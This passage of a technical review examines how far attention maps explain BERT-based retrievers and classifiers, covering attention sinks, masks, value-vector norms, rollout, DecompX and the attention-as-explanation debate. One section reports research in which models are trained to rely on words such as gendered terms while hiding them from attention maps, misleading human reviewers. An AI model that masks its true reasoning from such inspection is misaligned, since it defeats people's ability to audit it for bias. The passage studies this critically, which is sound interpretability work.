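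The roles of [CLS] and [SEP] are less clear. *GoalBERT* (Giacalone, 2024) concludes that they can summarise the query. When Giacalone and Zanibbi replaced all the special tokens with the nearest query words, nDCG@10 fell significantly, to 0.733, a larger drop than when they replaced [MASK] alone. This fits the idea that the other special tokens hold information that no single word does.

Sentence Transformers advises removing special tokens from heatmaps because they carry signals from attention sinks, tokens that attract attention whatever the text is about. Removing them makes the heatmap easier to read, but it then leaves out what those tokens contribute to the score.

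### The wrong attention mask

An attention map of a ColBERT query also depends on the attention mask, a setting that is easy to get wrong. The mask is a list of ones and zeros that determines which tokens the others can attend to, and is unrelated to the [MASK] token. Giacalone and Zanibbi confirmed that in ColBERTv2 no token can attend to a [MASK], although the [MASK] tokens can attend to the rest of the query. Changing the number of [MASK] tokens therefore does not change the vectors of the query words or of the other [MASK] tokens.

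In a correct map of the snowfall query, the 26 [MASK] columns are zero, so only 192 of the 1,024 weights can be above zero. Typing the padding into an ordinary BERT tokenizer produces a different map, because the tokenizer marks every token as available. In the earlier invented example, "snowfall" gave itself a weight of 0.67. If each of the 26 [MASK] tokens has a scaled dot product of 0, the sum of the exponentials grows from 11.11 to 37.11, that weight falls to 0.20, and the [MASK] tokens together get 0.70. Query words would then appear to get most of their information from the padding, which is impossible in ColBERTv2.

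Other models do let query words attend to [MASK]. *Jina-ColBERT-v2* (Jha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a multilingual retriever trained this way. In a controlled comparison, allowing this attention raised nDCG@10 from 54.9 to 58.8 on Japanese and from 34.4 to 52.9 on Chinese. An attention map with zeros in the [MASK] columns would be wrong for this model. The *ColTokenizer* documentation for Lightning IR, another retrieval library, lists attention to the padding as an option that is off by default, so users have to check the setting for each model.

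Sentence Transformers' *Modules* explains that the library uses one mask for attention and another for scoring. The [MASK] vectors count in MaxSim even if no token could attend to them. With punctuation filtering on, other tokens can attend to a full stop in a document, but the full stop has no column in the similarity table. After encoding, the library replaces the original `attention_mask` with the scoring mask and keeps the name, so anyone who uses the mask from the model's output to redraw the attention will get the wrong map.

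### Context inside the token vectors

Even a complete and correct similarity table is less informative than it seems, because each token's vector also contains information from the tokens around it. The table shows that "snowfall" in the query matched "snowfall" in the document with a similarity of 0.94, but not how much of that score comes from the word itself and how much from "average", "cm" or "nyc", which both encoders may have mixed into the vectors.

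*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) reports token similarities for the query "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?" ("What is the capital of France?"). The query token "Hauptstadt" ("capital") has a similarity of 0.9642 with the same word in the document and 0.9090 with "die" ("the"), the article just before it. "Hauptstadt" and "die" are not that close in meaning, so the article's vector probably includes much of the noun's meaning.

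The white-box analysis suggests that this happens most with common words. It measured how closely the vectors of the same word in different passages pointed in a single direction. Rarer words had more closely aligned vectors (a correlation of 0.77 with IDF), and fine-tuning made the effect much stronger. The vectors of common words varied more with the surrounding text. In the query "when did family feud come out ?", about a television show, "come" matched tokens outside the query 97% of the time, including "july", "released" and "happen". The vector seems to have represented something like a release date, so a reader needs the whole query to make sense of a line from "come" to "july".

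Context from outside the sentence can have the same effect. Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas encoded the last question of a conversation together with the earlier turns, which shifted the question's token vectors towards the conversation. Two tables could therefore have the same row labels but quite different similarities.

The online demo *Visualizing ColBERT Queries* lists, for each query token, the document tokens that MaxSim selects most often in a collection. Users can hover over a document token to read the text around it. The list shows whether a match such as "come" with "july" is typical or a single odd case. The demo also plots the query vectors to show which lie close together. Neither display shows how much of a similarity comes from the word itself and how much from its neighbours. To estimate that, a researcher could keep "snowfall" in the document, replace "NYC" with "Oslo", encode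 the text again and measure how much the "snowfall" similarity changes.

People also use the table to find the part of a text that answers a query, but it does this only moderately well. In *FGR-ColBERT*, Jarolím and Fajčík (2026) asked three annotators to mark the relevant words in 140 MS MARCO pairs. ColBERT's token scores matched the marks with an F1 of 51.67 (F1 combines the share of marked words a method finds with the share of its choices that are correct, here on a scale of 0 to 100). Extra training for this purpose raised the F1 to 64.51. This comparison tests what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, so ColBERT's lower figure does not make its table a less accurate record of the score. In the snowfall example, the table records the score accurately and gives "75" no credit.

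The table is least informative when a match fails. *Diagnosable ColBERT* (Remy, 2026) describes a search for "bartonellosis" that misses a report containing only "CSD", short for cat scratch disease, a form of bartonellosis. The low similarity between the two tokens could mean that the model represents the query, the abbreviation or both poorly. Remy proposes comparing each token vector with a separate map of medical concepts, which would show where the model places "bartonellosis" and "CSD". The paper supports this proposal with examples and the developer's own experience, but no controlled evaluation.

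## What happens between an attention weight and the final vector?

Dual encoders and ColBERT compare final vectors, but an attention map shows only the attention weights. Value vectors, residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers also affect the final vectors. Researchers have developed methods that include most of these in the analysis, but have tested them mainly on plain BERT and on classifiers.

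### Value vectors differ in length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of an attention head as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix, and $b^V$ is a learned constant. A token with a large weight contributes little if $f(x_j)$ is short. The researchers therefore measured the length of the product, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone.

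The table shows invented numbers for one token's update in the query "average snowfall nyc".

| Token | Weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| average | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| snowfall | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| nyc | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

BertViz would draw a thick line to [SEP] and a thin one to "snowfall", although "snowfall" contributes two and a half times as much.

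When Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia extracts, the lengths of the value vectors within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be short where its weight was large. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for all other tokens.

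Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the average weight hardly depended on frequency (0.06). This complicates the earlier finding that most last-layer heads in a fine-tuned ColBERT give common words more weight. If common words also have shorter value vectors in that model, these heads may pass on less information about them than the weights suggest. Checking this would require measuring the vector lengths in the retriever.

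Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out, or a long vector can point in a direction that later layers hardly use.

### Why [SEP] gets so much attention

*What Does BERT Look At?* found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 of 12 went to [SEP] across about 1,000 Wikipedia segments. If attention were spread evenly, the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token segment would together get about 1/64 of it.

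The researchers preferred to explain attention to [SEP] as a "no-op", an operation that does almost nothing. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. Attention seemed to go to [SEP] by default when the head's usual pattern did not apply. Another possible explanation is that [SEP] collects a summary of the text for other tokens to use. [SEP] should then attend broadly to the text, but it gave over 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

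The researchers also calculated gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an attention weight would affect BERT's prediction loss. From layer 5 onwards, where [SEP] starts to get a lot of attention, the gradients for its weights were very small. The short value vectors help to explain this. The derivative of the head's output with respect to $a_{ij}$ is $f(x_j)$, so changing the weight on a short vector changes the output very little. The gradients and the vector lengths both support the no-op explanation, but they are not fully independent evidence.

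A large weight on [SEP] still reduces the weights left for other tokens. In the invented table, removing [SEP] and rescaling the other weights would raise the weight of "snowfall" from 0.10 to 0.50 and its contribution from 0.20 to 1.00. A drawing that did this would make the head look five times as active as it is.

Attention may still concentrate on [CLS] and [SEP] after fine-tuning. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found heads that attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP]. The contributions of these words might not be negligible, because the vectors that the weights multiply vary so much in length. Researchers have to check separately whether attention to [SEP] matters in a retriever such as TAS-B.

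### Attention sinks

Attention sinks such as [SEP] occur in many kinds of model. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other text-generating models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere.

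In BERT, the sinks are mostly special tokens and punctuation. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) similarly found that sinks in a translation model depended on the type of token rather than its position. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found additional, weaker sinks, mostly in the middle layers. A reader who discounts only the best-known sinks could mistake one of these for a meaningful pattern.

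Researchers disagree about whether sinks do nothing. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a sink's value vector has much lower variance than those of other tokens, which fits the no-op explanation. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that a sink can also label tokens. In its mathematical example, every token after [SEP] attends almost entirely to [SEP] and receives the same addition to its vector, which marks these tokens as a group. The example shows that a sink can carry useful information, but it doesn't show that [SEP] does so in BERT.

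Attention sinks may have no single explanation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced sinks in GPT-2 to several components, but each is unnecessary in some other model that still has sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes giving every head an artificial sink. This sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

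In *Reducing Representational Interference in Retrieval Embeddings with Trainable Prefix Tokens*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea in retrievers. They put four trainable [DUMP] tokens in front of every query and passage, and fine-tuned six models with and without them. Average nDCG@10 over six datasets rose by 0.003 to 0.010 in the four [CLS]-pooled encoders, and by 0.023 and 0.040 in the two text-generating models.

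The researchers argue that [DUMP] tokens absorb attention that would otherwise let uninformative tokens affect the text vector. As evidence, they show that stop words in one of the encoders gave less last-layer attention to [CLS] and more to the [DUMP] tokens. But when a stop word attends to [CLS], information moves from [CLS] to the stop word. In the last layer this cannot affect the final [CLS] vector, which is the only one the retriever uses. This measurement therefore does not explain the accuracy gains, although the gains are real.

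### Different weights can give the same output

In a long text, a head could have different attention weights and still produce the same output. Suppose each value vector had only one number, with 1 for "average", 2 for "snowfall" and 3 for "nyc". Weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The rest of the network would receive the same number, even though "snowfall" has most of the weight in the first case and little in the second.

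Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens in real heads when a text has more tokens than the value vectors have numbers, which is 64 in BERT-base. Let $T$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the vectors $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, and let $a$ be the row of weights for one token, so that the head's output is $aT$. Every row of $T$ comes from a value vector of 64 numbers, so the rank of $T$ is at most 64. If $n > 64$, at least $n - 64$ independent directions $\tilde{a}$ satisfy $\tilde{a}T = 0$, and therefore

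$$(a + \tilde{a})\,T = aT$$

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the numbers in $\tilde{a}$ must sum to 0. This condition removes at most one direction. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them positive. With 66 or more tokens, infinitely many valid sets of weights usually give the same output. For a passage of 150 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 85 independent directions without changing the output.

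Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder "effective attention". It is identical to ordinary attention in texts of up to 64 tokens and differs more as texts get longer. The peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappears in effective attention, which is consistent with the explanation that attention to [SEP] is a no-op.

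Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so its values are not shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose values are valid shares. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds a condition missing from the original proof, that the head must be able to produce the alternative weights from its own queries and keys. This can rule out some of the alternatives.

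The proof often comes up in the wider debate about attention as explanation, but its consequences for a retriever's maps are fairly narrow. Two possible maps of a long passage may differ strikingly yet give the passage the same vector. The map still correctly shows the weights the head used. The proof does not affect the snowfall query and document, or a 32-token ColBERT query.

### Tokens become mixtures

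Brunner and colleagues also measured how much tokens mix in BERT. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each later vector in 408 sentence pairs. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the contribution to its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, about 30% of vectors depended more on some other token than on their own.

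The labels are still informative, however. Using a simple learned transformation, the researchers could identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. So a late-layer vector labelled "snowfall" can usually be recognised as "snowfall", even though most of what shaped it came from elsewhere in the text.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace weights back to the original tokens. For each layer $\ell$, rollout averages the attention maps of all heads into one matrix $A_\ell$. It then gives half the weight to the token itself, to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

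$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\, \hat{A}_1$$

This invented example uses a two-layer model and a three-token input. In the first layer, "snowfall" attends to "nyc" with weight 0.80. In the second layer, [CLS] attends to "snowfall" with weight 0.80, and to "nyc" and itself with weight 0.10 each. The table shows the relevant rows after the adjustment for the residual connection.

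| Row | [CLS] | snowfall | nyc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, [CLS] | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| First layer, [CLS] | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First layer, snowfall | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| First layer, nyc | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

To find how much "nyc" contributes to the final [CLS] vector, rollout adds up the three possible paths:

$$0.55 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.23$$

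The same calculation gives 0.25 for "snowfall" and 0.52 for [CLS]. The second-layer map gave "snowfall" eight times as much weight as "nyc", but rollout makes them almost equal because much of what [CLS] received from "snowfall" had come from "nyc".

Rollout treats an attention weight as the share of information a token passes on, which ignores the length of the token's value vector. It also gives all heads equal weight, counts attention and the residual connection as always contributing half each, and leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as showing how attention spreads, rather than how the vectors change.

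Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow from an input token to a later vector. They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. Each word's effect had a rank correlation of 0.29 with its raw last-layer attention, 0.71 with its rollout score and 0.70 with its flow score.

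The improvement over raw attention almost disappeared on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradient-based importance was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. TAS-B also builds on DistilBERT, so the good results from the small verb model are a poor guide to how well rollout would describe TAS-B.

### Residual connections and normalisation

The equal split in rollout turns out to be a bad approximation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of each token's updated vector comes from the other tokens. They compared the length of the combined contribution from other tokens with the length of the token's own contribution:

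$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{others} \rVert}{\lVert \text{others} \rVert + \lVert \text{own} \rVert}$$

They included normalisation by applying it to each part of the sum separately, which works provided that every part uses the standard deviation of the whole. The table shows how the average for BERT-base depends on what the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | Share from other tokens |
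|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual vector | 22.3% |
| The same, with the normalisation after attention | 18.8% |

A head's map may suggest that a token takes almost everything from its neighbours, even when the vector that leaves the attention step is still mostly the token's own. Brunner and colleagues estimate that only 30.6% comes from the token itself after one layer, which seems to conflict with this, but their measure is different. They add up the separate influences of all the other tokens, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues first combine those tokens' vectors, which can partly cancel out. Brunner and colleagues' gradients also cover the feed-forward layer and measure sensitivity to small changes.

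Rare words took in less context than common ones in BERT-base. This fits the earlier finding that rare words have more stable vectors in ColBERT, but the pattern did not appear in the smaller versions of BERT.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) adds each layer's second residual connection and normalisation step to the analysis, then combines the layers with rollout. The table shows the average rank correlations between its results and gradient-based importance in BERT models fine-tuned for three classification tasks.

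| Included in rollout | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, equal residual share | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Value vectors, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Value vectors and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

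Including more of the network usually helps, but adding only the first normalisation step makes the result much worse. A layer's two normalisation steps have unusually large or small scaling factors in the same dimensions but with opposite effects, so including only one distorts the analysis. The 18.8% in the previous table includes only the first step, so it describes the attention step rather than the whole layer. Gradient-based importance is also an imperfect standard, so a correlation of 0.78 shows some agreement between the two methods but does not prove that either is faithful.

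### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer cannot bring in information from other tokens, but it can change the relative strength of the information already in a token's vector. If the vector for "snowfall" contains information about "nyc", the layer can strengthen that part and weaken the rest.

The feed-forward layer's effect on each token's contribution is difficult to measure because the layer contains a non-linear function, so its effect on a sum of inputs can't be found by adding up its effects on each input. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients, a method that divides a function's output among its inputs so that the shares add up exactly. They then compared maps of token contributions before and after each step. The feed-forward layers changed the maps, especially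 in the third layer and the ninth to eleventh. Among other effects, they strengthened links between pieces of the same word.

The residual connection and normalisation after the feed-forward layer undid much of this change. In most layers, the residual connection added a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. Normalisation then shrank the few dimensions in which the feed-forward layer had its largest effects. The cancellation was weaker in the tenth and eleventh layers, close to where a retriever takes its final vectors.

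Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, went furthest in combining these corrections. Rollout reduces each token's contribution to a single number at every layer, which loses its direction. DecompX instead splits each vector into one part per input token and passes all the parts through every layer:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

The parts that DecompX assigns to the tokens always add up to the real vector. At the feed-forward layer, DecompX replaces the non-linear function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output for the current input. It also divides the network's learned constants among the tokens by a fixed rule. Other reasonable choices would produce a different split, but DecompX did better than earlier methods in standard tests of faithfulness on classifiers.

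### Gaps that remain

| Method | Value vectors | Residual connections | Normalisation | Feed-forward layers | Combines layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | no | no | no | no | no |
| Vector lengths, 2020 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Effective attention | only to remove weights without effect | no | no | no | no |
| Rollout | no | assumed equal share | no | no | as single numbers |
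| Vector lengths, 2021 | yes | first | first | no | no |
| GlobEnc | yes | both | both | no | as single numbers |
| Vector lengths, 2023 | yes | both | both | yes | no |
| DecompX | yes | both | both | approximated | as vectors |

Even DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed, so its estimate of a word's contribution can differ from the effect of deleting the word. A word's share of MaxSim can also differ from that effect.

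A retriever also needs one more step, because a document's vector affects the score only through its dot product with the query vector. For a dual encoder with [CLS] pooling, the parts from DecompX would divide the score like this:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_k E_Q(q) \cdot x_{\text{CLS} \leftarrow k}$$

The part of the document vector that comes from "snowfall" could be the longest and still add nothing to the score if it is at right angles to the query vector. It could lower the score if it points away from the query vector. How much each word in a document contributes to the score would therefore depend on the query.

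## Do experiments find that attention weights explain a model's output?

Experiments generally find that attention weights are a weak guide to which words caused a model's output, although they do better than a random ranking. Most of this evidence comes from text classifiers with a single attention layer. None of the studies that started the debate tested a retriever, so their results apply only partly to retrievers.

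### Correlation with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models built around a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, with one weight per word, and a classifier turns the average into an output. The tasks included sorting film reviews, recognising diabetes in medical records and answering questions about news articles.

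If the weights show importance, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance do. Jain and Wallace tested this with two such measures, the gradient of the output with respect to each word and leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output moves when a word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.37 means just over two-thirds of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The table shows the average τ for some of the tasks. The "separate words" model replaces the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word on its own.

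| Task and predicted class | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Medical records, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, even though the same noise would have lowered their agreement too.

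The last column suggests a better explanation, since attention matches the gradients much more closely when each vector contains information about only one word. In a BiLSTM, the vector labelled "waste" also reflects the rest of the review. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that nothing in a classifier's training makes it preserve each word's identity. They propose extra training to keep the vectors close to their words, including the masked-word prediction that BERT uses, and report that it makes attention more credible as an explanation. BERT may therefore have an advantage. Its last-layer vectors usually remain identifiable, as Brunner and colleagues found, but they also contain a lot of information from other tokens.

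### Removing items by weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. The main models were recurrent networks whose last attention layer gave each sentence one weight. They removed a sentence by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1.

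Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, and in only 8% to 12% did the class change when the top sentence was removed but not when a random one was. The class rarely changed probably in part because several sentences in a text often point to the same class.

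Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time until the model's predicted class changed, and compared different orders of removal. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, and ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight did better still. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

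A change in the predicted class is a coarse measure of importance, since a sentence could lower the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 and still count as unimportant. The researchers also note that they did not test multi-head self-attention, which BERT uses.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one film review, the model gave "waste" a high weight and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. When they put most of the weight on "was" instead, the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006.

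To find such alternatives, they searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ that left the output $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged. With one alternative per text, the search for a binary classifier is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ, and its maximum is about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to this maximum. The main exception was records that the model classified as showing diabetes. In these, a few words seem to have decided the output, and moving attention away from them changed it. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap of the original weights can mislead, because a very different heatmap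 would fit the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected this argument. The component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so weights chosen separately do not belong to any trained model. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that this component might be unlikely to produce the altered weights. The search also has a lot of freedom, because it can adjust 179 weights in an average film review, one per token, to preserve a single number, and it starts afresh for every review. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one.

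### Training an alternative model

A fairer test is to train a second model that makes the same predictions with different attention on every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such an "adversary" $a$ to imitate an ordinary model $b$ by lowering

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the difference between the two models' outputs, KL is another measure of the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much KL counts. On film reviews, one adversary's outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while the JSD between their weights averaged 0.405. So models can produce nearly the same outputs with different attention, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those found by the search for each text.

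They also tested whether the weights contain useful information by giving them to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the anaemia task is to tell acute from chronic cases.

| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
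| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with any it learned itself, and the adversary's weights mostly made it perform worse. So the BiLSTM's weights pick out words that are useful for the task. But this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because its vector for each word also contains information from the rest of the text.

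As the second row shows, equal weights lowered the BiLSTM's score only slightly on SST. On two news datasets, they lowered it by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets from their other tests, arguing that attention cannot explain a model's output if the model does not need attention. Their argument also weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from those datasets, since changing an unnecessary component should have little effect.

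Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the trained adversary does much to answer the question. It has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards similar attention. A large difference in attention is also hard to interpret, because the adversary could have found other relevant words or attended to irrelevant ones. The result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce attention different from the original model's in question answering and in inference between sentences.

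### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

$I$ is the set of words to hide. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 3.27 when these words get 96.2% of the attention and almost zero when they get 0.001%.

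One experiment used BERT to judge film reviews, each followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers blocked attention between the two parts, so information from the review could reach [CLS] only through direct attention. Training then reduced the review's share of [CLS] attention from 96.2% to 0.001%, measured in the head where that share was highest. Accuracy stayed above 90%, compared with 50% for a model that did not see the review. In a simpler model, the vectors of the words that received little attention grew longer, which made up for their small weights. This is an extreme case of the variation in value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. It was unnecessary in a BiLSTM, which could pass the information to neighbouring words first.

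Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students biographies highlighted according to the attention of BiLSTMs that predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. The models' accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.3% without gendered words, so they relied partly on gender. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, yet they rated the highlights almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention).

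These results show that a low attention weight is poor evidence that a model ignores a word, which matters if someone uses an attention map to check a search system for bias. Ordinary retrievers are trained without such a penalty, so the results do not establish that their maps give low weights to words they rely on.

### Why not use attribution?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that most people who read attention weights want to know which input words mattered to the output, and that other methods answer this question directly. A simple one multiplies the gradient of the output $f$ by the word's starting vector $x_i$:

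$$\text{importance}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

This gradient calculation covers the whole path from the word to the output, while an attention weight describes one step along it. It also needs only one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

They do not claim that attribution is always right. Deleting a word can create an unnatural text, so a fall in the output may reflect the damage to the text more than the word's importance. Scores for single words also reveal little about how words interact, which is a serious limitation when the output depends on two texts. These researchers still regard the role of attention heads as a legitimate subject of research. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, also treats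 attention maps as insufficient for transformers, the family of models that includes BERT.

### How much applies to a BERT retriever?

In the recurrent classifiers, attention is applied just before the output layer, after the BiLSTM has already mixed information from different words. In BERT, attention is the only step that mixes information between tokens, and it happens in every layer, so the finding that equal weights do little harm probably does not apply to BERT as a whole. The weak correlations may well apply, since BERT's vectors also mix information from different tokens and each map covers only one of 144 heads.

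A retriever's score also differs from a class probability in having no upper or lower limit. A probability hardly changes when the classifier is already confident. If the classifier's raw score falls from −4.6 to −5.6, the probability drops only from 0.010 to 0.004, which would count as almost no change in Jain and Wallace's test. The same fall of 1 in a retriever's dot product could move a document many places down the list.

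Whether different weights can give the same output depends on what counts as the output. For the 13-token snowfall document, the [CLS] row of one last-layer head has 13 weights. If only the score for a single query has to stay the same, the weights must sum to 1 and preserve that score, which leaves 11 independent directions for small changes. But if the document's whole vector has to stay the same, so that its score is unchanged for every query, a text this short will usually have no alternative weights. The vector therefore constrains the weights much more than a class probability does.

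The correlation test also needs a query, because gradients of the score would rank the document's words differently for "average snowfall nyc" than for "nyc". The document's attention maps do not depend on the query, so they cannot match both rankings.

### Tests on transformers

The test closest to TAS-B is still Abnar and Zuidema's, in which raw attention hardly correlated with gradient-based importance in a DistilBERT classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared five encoders, including BERT, on five classification datasets. They deleted the word that ranked highest on each importance measure and counted how often the predicted class changed. Averaged over all encoders and datasets, it changed in 5.4% or 8.4% of cases for attention, depending on the type, and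 in 8.2% or 11.7% for attention multiplied by its gradient. However, they put a separate attention layer on top of BERT, so the results do not describe BERT's own heads.

An attention weight cannot be negative, so it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for this problem in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* by removing or masking the input with the largest weight. A positive weight implies that the model should then become less confident in its prediction, so they counted a violation if its confidence rose. The table shows how often violations occurred for reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA).

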